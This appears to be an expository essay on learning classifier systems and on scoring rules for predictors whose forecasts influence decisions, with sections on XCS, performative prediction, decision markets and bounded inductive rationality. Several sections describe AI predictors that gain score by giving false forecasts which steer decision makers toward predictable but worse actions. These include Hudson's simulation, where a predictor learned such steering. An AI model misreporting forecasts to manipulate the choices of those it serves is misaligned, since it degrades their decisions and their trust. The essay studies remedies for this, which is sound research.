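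Even with sharing, low-reward niches are at risk of losing their rules. In the example, situation B comes up as often as A but has only a fifth as many rules. If the reward for the correct action in B were 10 instead of 200, the population would balance at one copy of a rule for B for every hundred for A, and a single unlucky deletion could remove it. XCS avoids this because a rule's accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the reward.

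### Weighting without selection

XCS uses accuracy both to select rules for breeding and to weight their predictions. Kovacs and Kerber (2004), in *High Classification Accuracy Does Not Imply Effective Genetic Search*, separated these two uses by switching off the genetic algorithm. Their version kept its initial random rules but still learned each rule's prediction and fitness, and combined them across rules to choose an answer.

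On the six-bit multiplexer, with the usual 400 rules, this version reached 100% correct answers sooner than the full XCS. Accurate rules for this problem are easy to find by luck, which makes the result less surprising. With 30% of symbols set to #, as in the experiment, about 45% of random conditions match only inputs that share the same right answer, so the system only has to learn which rules to ignore.

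On the harder 11-bit multiplexer, the version without evolution reached about 86% with 800 random rules and about 98% with 3,200, while the full XCS reached 100% with 800. Kovacs and Kerber don't recommend random rules as a practical method, because the number needed grows too quickly with the size of the problem. Given their results, Wilson's good six-bit performance is evidence that weighting by accuracy works, but little evidence that selection by accuracy discovers good rules. To test that, researchers need harder problems or a direct measure of the rules that evolved.

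### When selection by accuracy can succeed

Martin Butz and colleagues proved that XCS can learn some logical problems in polynomial time. The learning time grows polynomially with the number of input bits, but exponentially with the number of bits that a rule must specify before its accuracy starts to improve.

If half the symbols in a random population are specific, the chance that a rule has the right values in three particular positions is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. For ten positions, it is about 1 in a million. Selection cannot favor such a rule until one appears.

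The parity problem, which asks whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, is the extreme case. A rule that leaves out even one bit is right exactly half the time, so all incomplete rules are equally inaccurate. XCS has solved the 70-bit multiplexer, but Kovacs and Kerber point out that this doesn't mean it could learn every 70-bit function with similar effort, since many have no compact set of rules.

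The proof also assumes that every input is equally likely and that the system learns immediately whether its answer was right. An agent that moves through an environment breaks both assumptions, because its actions determine what it sees and rewards may arrive much later.

### Long chains of actions

With Wilson's settings, an error threshold of 10 cannot separate a good move from a wasted one when the agent is thirteen steps from food. Discounting less may not fix this, because it keeps distant rewards larger but also brings the values of neighbouring steps closer together.

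If a rule covers a good move and a wasted move equally often and predicts the midpoint of their values, its error is half the difference between those values. The values in the table are for a reward of 1000 at the goal.

| Discount factor | Error one step from the goal | Distance at which the error first falls below 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 145 | 9 steps |
| 0.95 | 25 | 19 steps |
| 0.99 | 5 | 1 step |

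Raising the factor from 0.71 to 0.95 roughly doubles the distance over which XCS can distinguish the moves. Raising it to 0.99 makes XCS accept the rule as accurate everywhere. A lower threshold would help, but it would also make XCS less tolerant of small errors.

In 2005 Butz, David Goldberg and Lanzi tried a different fix, scaling each correction to a rule's prediction by the rule's share of the fitness in its action set. A poor rule with 5% of the fitness therefore gets only 5% of the usual correction. This made XCS less sensitive to its settings and let it reliably solve large mazes, whereas earlier it had succeeded only on very small ones.

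The agent's experience can also be too uneven to expose a bad rule. *XCS Classifier System with Experience Replay* (Stein, Maier and colleagues, 2020) tested XCS on three standard control tasks. In MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, XCS failed in 29 of 30 runs. A Deep Q-Network (DQN), which uses a neural network to predict the value of each action, failed in 3.

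Stein and colleagues attribute the failures to overgeneral rules that XCS cannot identify as inaccurate. XCS measures a rule's error only in the situations the agent visits, so a rule can appear perfectly accurate even if it would be wrong in many situations that the agent rarely or never visits. Rare rewards make this worse. If the car is rewarded only at the top of the hill, every rule that predicts zero reward is perfectly accurate until the car first gets there. These rules lose no accuracy as they become more general, so the genetic algorithm keeps copying them until they dominate the population.

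To check this explanation, the researchers started each attempt from a random state. XCS no longer failed in MountainCar or in a task that requires a chain of 16 states. In the third task, balancing a pole on a cart, random starts made the problem much harder because the controller had to recover from any angle and speed. The fix also requires an environment that the designer can reset to any state, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere.

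### More training on the same experience

The main purpose of the same experiments was to test experience replay, a method DQN relies on that stores past experiences and trains on random samples of them. Stein and colleagues expected it to help XCS too, because with more updates a rule's error estimate settles sooner, which makes selection more reliable. Their version trained on four stored experiences at each step.

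Replay worked well on tasks with an immediate reward. In one, XCS had to name the colour of a point in a small picture of the video game character Mario. Replay cut its average prediction error from 189 to 70 and raised its average reward from 880 to 945 out of 1000. On a version of the multiplexer with continuous inputs, the error fell from 147 to 67.

Lower error did not always bring more reward. On a breast cancer data set, replay cut the error from 24.0 to 15.8, but average reward fell slightly, from 996 to 989. The researchers attributed the drop to a slower start, since replay began only after 1,000 steps and the extra breeding at first produced many short-lived rules.

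On the control tasks, experience replay made overgeneralisation in XCS worse. The stored experiences came from the same few situations the agent met along its path, so sampling them at random repeated the imbalance. Error estimates settled faster, but at values that were too low, and overgeneral rules gained credit sooner.

DQN did at least as well as XCS on all three control tasks, with or without replay. This counts against evolving rules by accuracy, but it doesn't support payoff-based credit, because DQN also learns by reducing the error in its predictions of reward. DQN adjusts one shared network, whereas XCS selects which of many separate rules to keep.

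### Whole rule sets and the cost of mapping every action

XCS uses memory and learning time on rules for useless actions, but accuracy-based credit doesn't require this. *Accuracy-based Learning Classifier Systems* (Bernadó-Mansilla and Garrell-Guiu, 2003) introduced UCS, which also selects rules by accuracy but keeps only those for correct answers. UCS can do this because a teacher supplies the right answer. An agent that learns from rewards has to find out what rewards the other actions bring before it can know which action is best.

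Evolving whole rule sets is another way to avoid a complete map. In these "Pittsburgh-style" systems, each member of the population is a full policy, and its fitness is its average return. In *Pittsburgh Learning Classifier Systems for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Bishop, Gallagher and Browne (2022) compared one such system, PPL-ST, with XCS on FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into holes, and sometimes slips sideways. They ran each system 30 times in each of twelve environments, which combined three grid sizes with four probabilities of slipping.

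PPL-ST did better than XCS in six environments and worse in four, with no significant difference in the other two. At the highest slip rate tested, 50%, PPL-ST did better on every grid size. XCS had trouble at that rate even with random starting states and Lanzi's correction for noise. But XCS did better on the largest grid at slip rates of 10% and 30%, so PPL-ST's advantage did not grow steadily with difficulty.

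XCS also used far more rules than PPL-ST. On the middle grid with a 30% slip rate, it averaged 272 rules for its best actions, against about 18 for PPL-ST. These counts exclude rules for inferior actions, so XCS's complete map does not explain the difference. XCS had many overlapping rules for the same choices, which makes its policy harder to read.

These results favour payoff less clearly than they first appear to. Bishop and colleagues gave the systems equal numbers of breeding events but not equal experience, so PPL-ST used about 576 million episodes in the largest noisy environments, several orders of magnitude more than XCS. PPL-ST's score was also that of the best rule set in its population, measured in the same way as the fitness used to select that rule set.

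PPL-ST selects whole policies by payoff, but within each policy's rule set it relies less on rules whose payoff is hard to predict. A rule's strength is its predicted payoff minus the standard deviation of its errors. In the earlier example, "always go left" would have a strength of 500 − 500 = 0, so the steady rule that earns 200 in situation B would beat it.

Accuracy-based rule systems have had their clearest successes in classification and function approximation. Stein and colleagues found few published tests of XCS on well-known control tasks, and the 2026 work on Kolmogorov-Arnold classifier systems is also about function approximation.

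## Proofs about predictors whose forecasts steer the decision

An agent that acts on its predictions can change what happens next, whereas in a classification task the right answer stays the same whatever the system predicts. If one of the agent's components wrongly predicts that an action will fail, the agent may never try that action, so the error never shows up in the component's record.

Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem by modelling a decision maker who asks an expert what each possible action would lead to, takes one of the actions, and pays the expert according to how accurate the forecast was. The same mathematics applies inside a learning agent if the expert is a predictor such as a world model, the decision maker is the process that chooses actions, and the payment is credit. The proofs assume that the predictor makes whichever forecast has the highest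 expected score. Training that reliably favours high-scoring forecasts could have the same effect, even if the predictor has no motives.

### Where the guarantee of honesty stops

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that most work on proper scoring rules assumes the forecast has no effect on the event. John McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the person paying her can influence what happens.

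Under the Brier score, a forecaster who reports r for an event with probability p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The report normally affects only the second term, so honesty minimizes the penalty. If the forecast also affects p, the forecaster can reduce the first term by making the event easier to predict. That term is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and zero when the outcome is certain, whether that outcome is a disaster or a success.

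### The impossibility result

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 how this incentive can lead to a bad decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) restates their example, in which one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. The decision maker takes whichever action has the higher forecast chance of success, then rewards the predictor with the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The score is zero if that probability was 1 and negative if it was lower.

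| | Honest forecast | False forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success, first action | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Stated chance of success, second action | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Action taken | First | Second |
| Real chance of success | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Expected log score | −0.69 | −0.56 |

The predictor does better by understating the first action's chance of success. The decision maker then takes the second action, whose forecast is honest, and never finds out that the other forecast was false. The predictor gains because an event with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance, but the decision maker's chance of success falls by half.

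Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem affects every symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that would give the same scores if the outcomes swapped labels. If the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no such rule meets even a weak standard they called quasi-strict properness, which requires a strict incentive to be honest only about the action taken and no incentive to lie about the others. The theorem applies directly to accuracy-based credit, which is symmetric by definition because it ignores whether the predicted outcome is good or bad.

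Scoring rules that treat success and failure differently can avoid the problem. Othman and Sandholm found one for two outcomes, and Chen and Kash (2011) later derived it from a more general theorem in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*. If the stated chance of success is p, the score is 2p − p² for a success and −p² for a failure. This equals 1 for a success, or 0 for a failure, minus the Brier penalty. An honest forecast scores p² on average, which is 0.25 for the better action in the example and 0.0625 for the worse one, so the predictor no longer gains from the lie. Some calibration rewards for language models have this form, with a reward for a correct answer and a Brier penalty on the stated confidence.

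Paying forecasters only for improving on an earlier forecast doesn't remove their incentive to lie. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, where traders take turns revising a public forecast for each action. The market pays them for improving the forecast of the action taken and cancels all bets on the other actions. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 1/3.

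If she reports this, the company invests in wind, where she has not improved the market's forecast, so she earns zero. If she also claims that wind is certain to fail, the company invests in solar, and her correction to the solar forecast earns her an expected 2/9 under a quadratic score. In this case, the lie steers the company to the action the market was most wrong about.

### Taking every action some of the time

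In Othman and Sandholm's example, the predictor benefits from a false forecast because nobody tests it. Chen and Kash proved that a strictly proper scoring rule exists whenever the decision maker gives every action some chance of being chosen, regardless of the forecasts. Such a rule gives the predictor a strict incentive to be honest about all the actions.

Chen and colleagues give a simple way to build such a rule. The decision maker scores the forecast for the action she took, then divides that score by the probability with which she took it. Suppose she takes the action with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. She then scores the second forecast one time in ten, but multiplies its score by ten. On average, each forecast counts once, as if she had tested both. In the earlier example, the honest report now scores −0.69 − 0.56, or about −1.26, and the lie scores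 −0.92 − 0.56, or −1.48.

Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know which questions the assistant is likely to choose, they neglect the rest. They have reason to prepare equally for every question only if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

The disadvantage is that the decision maker must sometimes take an action she knows is bad, possibly the worst available. She can make this as rare as she likes, but the rarer it is, the more the score must be multiplied. If an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being taken, its score is multiplied by 10,000. Hudson adds that people often cannot commit to taking a terrible action at random, and that in machine learning, tiny probabilities require enormous amounts of training data.

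Choosing actions at random doesn't ensure honest forecasts unless the forecasts are also scored in the right way. Chen and Kash studied a decision maker who chooses between two actions with probabilities proportional to their forecast chances of success. They found a score that made honest reporting the best strategy for a single predictor, but not for traders in a market. When the market already has the correct forecasts of 0.8 and 0.7, a trader gains by changing both to 0.75. No later trader who shares her beliefs gains by changing them back, so the decision maker can no longer tell which action is better.

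Random exploration in XCS already does part of what this remedy requires, because it eventually tests rules that wrongly predict failure for good actions. An agent that stops exploring once it is in use loses this safeguard.

### Paying an expert for a recommendation

A decision maker who won't act at random can ask the expert to recommend one action and forecast only its results, instead of forecasting the results of every action. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out which payment rules ensure that the expert does best by recommending the best action and forecasting honestly.

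Paying an expert only for accuracy can lead the expert to recommend the worse decision. Suppose a firm can launch a product, which has ten equally likely results ranging from no profit to a very large one, or close down, which certainly brings no profit. The firm pays the expert according to a version of the Brier score for which higher is better. It equals twice the probability given to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities. An honest forecast earns 2 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 if the firm launches and 2 − 1 = 1 if it closes down, so the expert recommends closing down.

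In Oesterheld and Conitzer's general version, the best action leads to one of m equally likely outcomes and earns the expert 1/m, while an action certain to have a bad outcome earns 1. The expert therefore gains less from recommending the best action as the number of its possible outcomes grows.

They proved that, along with a good recommendation, a proper rule can strictly reward honesty only about the results' expected utility, or average value to the decision maker. It cannot strictly reward honesty about how much the results might vary or how likely a particular outcome is. Any extra payment for getting those details right would be larger for some actions than for others, and could lead the expert to recommend an action with more predictable details.

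All the rules that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the outcome. A fixed gift of shares makes the expert want the best result, but the decision maker doesn't learn from it how good that result is likely to be. She can learn this by selling shares at a rising price.

For example, suppose each share pays $1 per unit of utility, and the price starts at zero and rises steadily by $1 for every share bought. If the expert recommends the best action, which has an expected utility of 6, the expert keeps buying until the price reaches $6. The six shares cost $18 in total and pay $36 on average, for an expected profit of $18. If the expert instead recommended an action with an expected utility of 4, buying four shares would be best, for an expected profit of $8. The expert therefore prefers to recommend the better action, and the number of shares bought reveals that action's expected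 utility.

The decision maker must never let the expert hold a negative number of shares, because the expert would then profit from failure. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend this result to groups of experts whose private information could be anything. Unlike traders in an ordinary prediction market, none of these experts may bet against the project. The decision maker also cannot pay experts according to how much they change her mind, because a strictly proper rule gives positive expected pay even to an expert whose information turns out to be worthless to her.

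These limits have no drawback when the only outcomes are success and failure, because the chance of success describes the whole forecast. With more outcomes, rewarding accuracy conflicts more with rewarding payoff. A component that effectively chooses the action needs payoff-based credit, which rises with the quality of the result.

There may still be room for a small accuracy bonus. Boeken and colleagues proved that in some decision problems, adding a suitably scaled accuracy score to a payment for utility makes the combined rule strictly proper. This is compatible with Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem, which has to hold for all possible beliefs, including cases where two actions are almost equally good and even a tiny bonus could change the recommendation. If the best action is better than the others by a clear margin, a small enough bonus cannot change the expert's recommendation.

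### Forecasts that change the event itself

So far, the forecast has affected the outcome only through a decision maker's choice among listed actions. In performative prediction more generally, a published forecast can change the event through any reader's reaction. Such a forecast is true if it matches the event's probability after publication. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues call a forecast that does this a fixed point and use it as their standard of honesty.

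In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI publishes a probability of p, the actual probability becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

This gives three true forecasts: 10%, 60% and 90%. The table compares them with two false ones under the Brier score, where lower penalties are better.

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected Brier penalty |
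|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecast that a run is certain scores best, but it is false, because making it leaves a run almost certain rather than certain. If the AI had to choose among the true forecasts, the score would give it no reason to prefer the one where the bank probably survives.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where only one forecast is true but a false one scores better. They also showed that if a smooth relationship between forecast and event is drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast is almost never true, leaving aside forecasts that rule out some outcome completely.

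Under the Brier score, exaggerating a true forecast by a small amount d adds only about d² to the penalty for inaccuracy. But it also shifts the event's probability by an amount proportional to d, which can make the event easier to predict. For small enough d, this gain is larger than the added penalty. The main exceptions are forecasts that have no influence and events with a probability of exactly 50%, where a small shift barely affects predictability.

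Even a forecast with modest influence on an event can be far from the event's actual probability. Suppose that raising the forecast by 10 percentage points raises the event's probability by 2 points, and that a forecast of 87.5% would be accurate. The predictor gets its best expected Brier score by announcing 100%, which makes the event's probability 90%. The resulting error of 10 points is the largest that this amount of influence can cause when there are two outcomes.

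Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes. The best forecast's average distance from the actual probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to wrongly moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. The simulations used simple linear models, so we can't infer from them how large the errors would be for real forecasts.

For two outcomes, a scoring rule can be designed to make the error as small as desired, if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But the penalties then become extremely uneven. A mistake near 67% might be penalized millions of times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%, so a model trained on the rule might learn little about events near 50%. For three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

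Some events have no true forecast. Boeken and colleagues describe a simplified epidemic in which forecasting a large outbreak with probability above 50% leads to social distancing, which prevents the outbreak, while any other forecast leads to no distancing and a large outbreak, so every forecast is wrong. The problem disappears if the forecaster makes two conditional forecasts, "few cases with distancing" and "many cases without it", because both are true whatever the government does. But conditional forecasts bring back Othman and Sandholm's problem, because the forecaster can still influence which condition occurs and therefore which forecast is tested.

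### Training that holds the outcome fixed

These results describe a predictor that finds the best-scoring forecast while taking its own influence into account. Some training procedures don't reward this influence, and Oesterheld and colleagues showed that these procedures lead to true or nearly true forecasts.

One such procedure is repeated risk minimisation. The predictor makes a forecast, the developer observes how often the event happens, and training fits the predictor to those results as if they did not depend on the forecast. In the example where the true forecast is 87.5%, a first forecast of 50% leads to an event probability of 80%. The next forecast is therefore 80%, which leads to a probability of 86%, and later forecasts approach 87.5%. Repeated gradient descent does the same in smaller steps.

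When there are several true forecasts, the predictor's first forecast determines which one it reaches. In the bank example, a first forecast of 50% leads to 10%, while one of 70% leads to 90%. Training does not push the predictor towards the more predictable result or towards the one that is better for the bank.

Prediction markets can also produce nearly true forecasts if each trader has little influence on the price. No-regret learning, in which a learner's average performance approaches that of the best fixed alternative, can too. This result depends on defining regret by comparing forecasts on the outcomes that actually occurred, as Oesterheld and colleagues do. In the different setting used in earlier work, no-regret learners converge on the best-scoring forecast instead of a true one.

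Most predictors learn from recorded data, where outcomes are fixed in much the same way. Hudson lists several ways the incentive could still return. A model might learn to search among possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score. A model trained on historical data might behave differently once its forecasts can influence events. Developers might also keep whichever models have the best track records.

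The training method affects how components get credit. Gradient descent on recorded outcomes adjusts a component toward the forecast that would have been closer to what happened. Selection by track record compares total scores, which include any benefit a component gained by making events more predictable. An evolving rule population like that of XCS uses selection by track record, so a component could survive only because its forecasts steer the agent into predictable situations.

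### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson found a way to choose the best action without randomizing the choice or rewarding good outcomes. Each of two or more predictors is rewarded with its accuracy score minus the average score of the others. With two predictors, the rewards always add up to zero. If one predictor steers the decision towards a more predictable action, both accuracy scores rise by the same amount, so its reward doesn't change.

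The decision maker also needs a suitable rule for handling disagreements between forecasts. In Hudson's main version, the decision maker is optimistic, believing the more favourable forecast for each action and then taking the action that looks best.

Suppose both predictors in Othman and Sandholm's example understate the first action's chance of success as 0.2. The decision maker takes the second action, and both score zero. If one predictor switches to the honest forecast of 0.5, the decision maker believes it and takes the first action. The honest predictor's expected log score is −0.69 and the other's is −0.92, so the honest one gains 0.22 and the other loses 0.22. The shared false forecast is therefore unstable, because either predictor can raise its score by switching to the honest one.

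Hudson's proof extends this reasoning to any strictly proper symmetric score. It concerns equilibria, which are sets of forecasts where no predictor can improve its score by changing only its own forecast.

1. An honest predictor never has a negative expected score, because no other forecast of the chosen action can beat the truth on average. Since the scores add up to zero, every predictor must expect exactly zero in equilibrium.
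2. If some predictor exaggerates a worse action enough to get it chosen, another can report the truth about that action without changing the choice. It would then expect a positive score, so this cannot be an equilibrium.
3. If some predictor understates the best action, another can report the truth about it. The optimistic decision maker takes that action, and the honest predictor again expects a positive score.

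In every equilibrium, therefore, the decision maker takes the best action and all the predictors are honest about it. The predictors have no incentive to lie about the other actions, but their forecasts for those actions may still be somewhat wrong. Hudson also proved that any symmetric scoring rule with these properties must be zero-sum, so developers are unlikely to create this incentive to be honest by accident.

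The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Suppose instead that, in the solar and wind example, one predictor gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit, the other knows that it is 1/3, and both correctly give wind 2/5. An optimistic decision maker invests in solar even if the better-informed predictor is honest. She does the same if she averages the forecasts, because solar's average is 1/2. The better-informed predictor earns 2/9 from the other's mistake, but the company still makes the worse investment. Hudson is less concerned about this when both predictors are part of the same model, because they then have much the same information.

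Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user with random preferences chose actions based on the forecasts. Training deliberately let the predictor learn from its effect on the user's choice, which made steering as easy as possible to learn.

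Without zero-sum scoring, the predictor became the most accurate about the actions the user took, but its accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply. The user's results stopped improving at about the same time. With zero-sum scoring, both measures of accuracy and the user's results kept rising. If the developer had looked only at accuracy on the chosen actions, the steering predictor would have seemed the best.

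A second experiment tried to remove steering that a predictor had already learned. Plain zero-sum scoring, which scored the predictor against an identical frozen copy, worked about as well as the simpler fix of preventing the predictor from learning from its effect on the choice. A version that made two different forecasts, by randomly switching off parts of the network, removed steering faster and more completely. Plain zero-sum scoring would be more useful where developers cannot identify and block the route by which forecasts affect choices.

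Even a truthful forecast can lead to a bad decision if it groups outcomes in a misleading way. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) consider a choice between keeping old software and installing an update. The decision maker values the four possible outcomes at 10, 9, 5 and 0.

| Outcome | Value | Chance with old software | Chance with update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
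| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

With all four outcomes listed, the old software is worth 7.6 on average and the update 7.45. If the forecast lists only "success" and "failure", and the decision maker splits each probability evenly between the outcomes it covers, the old software appears to be worth 7.4 and the update 7.75. Every stated probability is correct, but the forecast omits that most of the update's failures would be major.

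Hudson and colleagues proved that no score for a single predictor can reliably reward choosing the right categories, then showed that using two predictors with the same beliefs makes this possible. The first predictor proposes a simple set of categories, and the second may split them further. If a split changes the decision, the second predictor gains and the first loses. The first predictor's best strategy is therefore to propose the simplest categories for which no further split would change the decision. Hudson and colleagues demonstrated the idea by having language models choose small sets of tests that let a weaker model judge computer code.

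### One predictor for results, another for accuracy

A simpler arrangement uses separate experts for recommending and forecasting. The first expert recommends an action and gets a share of the result, while the second forecasts what that action will lead to and is scored for accuracy. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which the first expert sometimes learns which action is best, and the decision maker always follows the recommendation when that happens. She can then safely reward the second expert with the Brier score, because that expert's forecast can no longer change her decision.

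This arrangement lets the two predictors have different information, but it doesn't combine what they know. If the forecaster can see that the recommendation is a mistake, the decision maker cannot act on its warning without giving the forecaster influence over the choice. That influence would give the forecaster a reason to prefer predictable actions.

Splitting the jobs also requires someone to measure how good the result was. Hudson objects that people often find it hard to specify what they value, and that an action might change the decision maker's values or her ability to report them honestly. Zero-sum scoring calculates payments without putting a value on the result. But the decision maker must still compare forecasts of everything that might happen under each action, which can be harder than judging the one result that did. Both methods need an outcome record that the predictors cannot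 alter. In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) makes this a design rule for paid AI advice, under which a report may inform the decision but must not influence the standard used to score it.

Actor-critic agents similarly separate prediction from choosing actions, but only partly, because the actor learns from the critic's predictions. A false prediction can therefore still discourage a good action. An agent that simply takes the action with the highest predicted reward has no such separation, because the forecasts rewarded for accuracy also determine which forecasts the agent tests.

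## A theory of agents that follow components which keep their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposed basing credit on both payoff and accuracy. Credit based on payoff can favour overgeneral rules, and credit based on accuracy can favour predictable actions over good ones. In the proposal, each component recommends an action and promises a reward for it. Roughly, the agent follows the component that promises the most reward, among those that kept their past promises.

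The theory is meant for agents that cannot work out everything that follows from what they know. Under standard decision theory, an agent betting on the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi should calculate the digit, which is probably impossible in practice. Oesterheld and colleagues wanted a standard that such an agent could meet by learning from many similar decisions.

In each round, the agent sees a finite set of options, chooses one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never observes the rewards the other options would have given. The components are programs called hypotheses, and the designer chooses which class of hypotheses the agent must consider, such as all programs that run within a certain time.

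### Why a record of rewards is not enough

Suppose each option is a number, and the agent's reward is the number it picks. One hypothesis always picks the largest number. Another picks the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. Given the same options, the first hypothesis never gets less reward than the second. But if the agent happens to try the first when the options are 0.2 and 0.4, and the second when they are 0.6 and 0.9, the first averages 0.4 and the second 0.6, so credit based on average reward would go to the wrong hypothesis.

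Promises remove this bias. The first hypothesis can promise 0.4 in the poor rounds and 0.9 in the rich ones, and keep both promises. In a rich round, the second hypothesis can keep a promise of at most 0.6, so the agent follows the first. Testing hypotheses at random would also remove the bias, but Oesterheld and colleagues did not want to assume that an agent always has randomness its environment cannot predict.

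### Promises, tests and records

The theory uses five terms:

- The agent's **estimate** is the reward it expects in the current round.
- A hypothesis's **promise** is the reward it predicts for the option it recommends.
- The agent **rejects** a hypothesis in any round where the promise is higher than the agent's estimate.
- A **test set** for a hypothesis is a set of rounds in which the agent took the option the hypothesis recommended.
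- The hypothesis's **record** is the sum of reward minus promise over its test set. A promise of 0.8 followed by a reward of 0.5 lowers the record by 0.3.

A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two requirements. The first, *no overestimation*, is that the agent's average estimate must not exceed its average reward in the long run. The second, *coverage*, is that for every hypothesis in the class, either the agent rejects the hypothesis only finitely many times, or the hypothesis's record, measured at the rounds where the agent rejects it, falls without limit.

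Together, these requirements limit the agent's estimates from above and below. If its estimates are low, the agent rejects many hypotheses and needs a bad record from each to justify rejecting it. Raising the estimates reduces the number of rejections, but the agent then has to earn the higher rewards it expects.

The record adds up signed errors, so good and bad luck cancel out. A hypothesis that promises 0.5 for a fair coin flip paying 0 or 1 is wrong by 0.5 every time, but its average signed error is zero. XCS averages the size of the errors, so it would rate the same hypothesis as inaccurate. Random rewards therefore don't count against a hypothesis whose promises are right on average.

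### Betting on distant digits of pi

In round t, the agent chooses between a sure payment, which changes from round to round, and a bet that pays 1 if the digit in position 2ᵗ of pi's binary expansion is 1 and nothing if it is 0. By round 100 the position is about 10³⁰. Suppose that no method within the agent's computing limits predicts these digits better than chance, and that half of them are 1s. The agent should then bet when the sure payment is below 0.5 and take the payment when it is above.

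Oesterheld and colleagues show how the requirements lead to this behaviour.

1. No overestimation alone says nothing about what to choose. An agent could always bet and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1, which are right on average.
2. Now add the hypothesis "take the sure payment" and let it promise exactly that payment. Its record is always zero, so the agent may reject it only finitely many times. From some round on, the agent's estimate is at least the sure payment.
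3. Next, add the hypothesis "bet on the digit", with a promise slightly below 0.5, such as 0.49. The bet pays 0.5 on average, so the record rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely many times too. The same is true for 0.499 and every other promise below 0.5, so in the long run the estimate is at least 0.5.
4. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least the larger of 0.5 and the sure payment, and its rewards must match that on average. As it cannot predict the digits, it can do this only by choosing correctly in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

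If the sure payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.8, always taking it earns 0.55 on average and always betting earns 0.5. The required estimates average 0.65, which the agent can earn only by betting when the payment is 0.3 and taking the payment when it is 0.8.

The promise in the third step must be below 0.5 because chance could otherwise push a fair record down for long periods. With a promise of 0.49, the expected record after a million tests is 10,000, while chance typically moves it by only about 500.

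### An auction that meets the criterion

Oesterheld and colleagues also describe an algorithm that satisfies both requirements. It gives each hypothesis an account in a virtual currency and holds an auction in every round.

1. Each hypothesis bids its promise, or everything in its account if that is less.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate.
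3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance. In one version, hypothesis number i gets 1/(n × i²) in round n.

Suppose one hypothesis always promises 0.6 and delivers it, while another promises 0.9 and delivers 0.2. If the second starts with 1.9 in its account, it wins twice, losing 0.7 each time. It then has only 0.5 left to bid, so the reliable hypothesis wins. The overpromising one wins again whenever its allowance raises its account above 0.6, and then loses at least 0.4. If it is first in the list, its allowance over the first million rounds totals about 14, enough for roughly 35 more wins.

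The agent tests each hypothesis repeatedly because a good one may have had bad luck at first. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so the agent never rules one out permanently. But the allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so bad choices become increasingly rare.

The accounts also explain why the algorithm meets the criterion. Accounts never go below zero, so the winners' total losses cannot exceed the total allowance. With the allowance above, the agent's average overestimate is at most about 0.012 after 1,000 rounds and 0.00002 after a million. Coverage holds because a hypothesis that the agent keeps rejecting must have an account too small to back its promise, even though its total allowance keeps growing. The hypothesis can only have lost that money by delivering less than it promised, so its record must be falling without limit.

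The auction can also remove strong overgeneral rules. With the rewards in Kovacs's example divided by 1000, "always go left" could promise 0.5 everywhere and break even if the agent followed it equally often in situations A and B. But once a narrower hypothesis promises 1 in A and has enough money to back that promise, the general rule wins only in B, where it earns nothing and loses 0.5 each time. It soon runs out of money, and "in B, go right" takes over. This requires the hypothesis class to contain the narrower hypothesis.

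### Accurate promises of low rewards

Suppose the agent can choose between a reward of 1/3 and a reward of 2/3. A hypothesis that recommends the 1/3 and promises exactly 1/3 is accurate. XCS would give the equivalent rule full accuracy and keep it. In this theory, the agent's estimate settles at 2/3, so the hypothesis never promises more than the agent expects, and the agent has no obligation to test it. Its low promise also limits its bid in the auction, so its allowance accumulates unspent. If the better option disappeared, the hypothesis could win the auction immediately.

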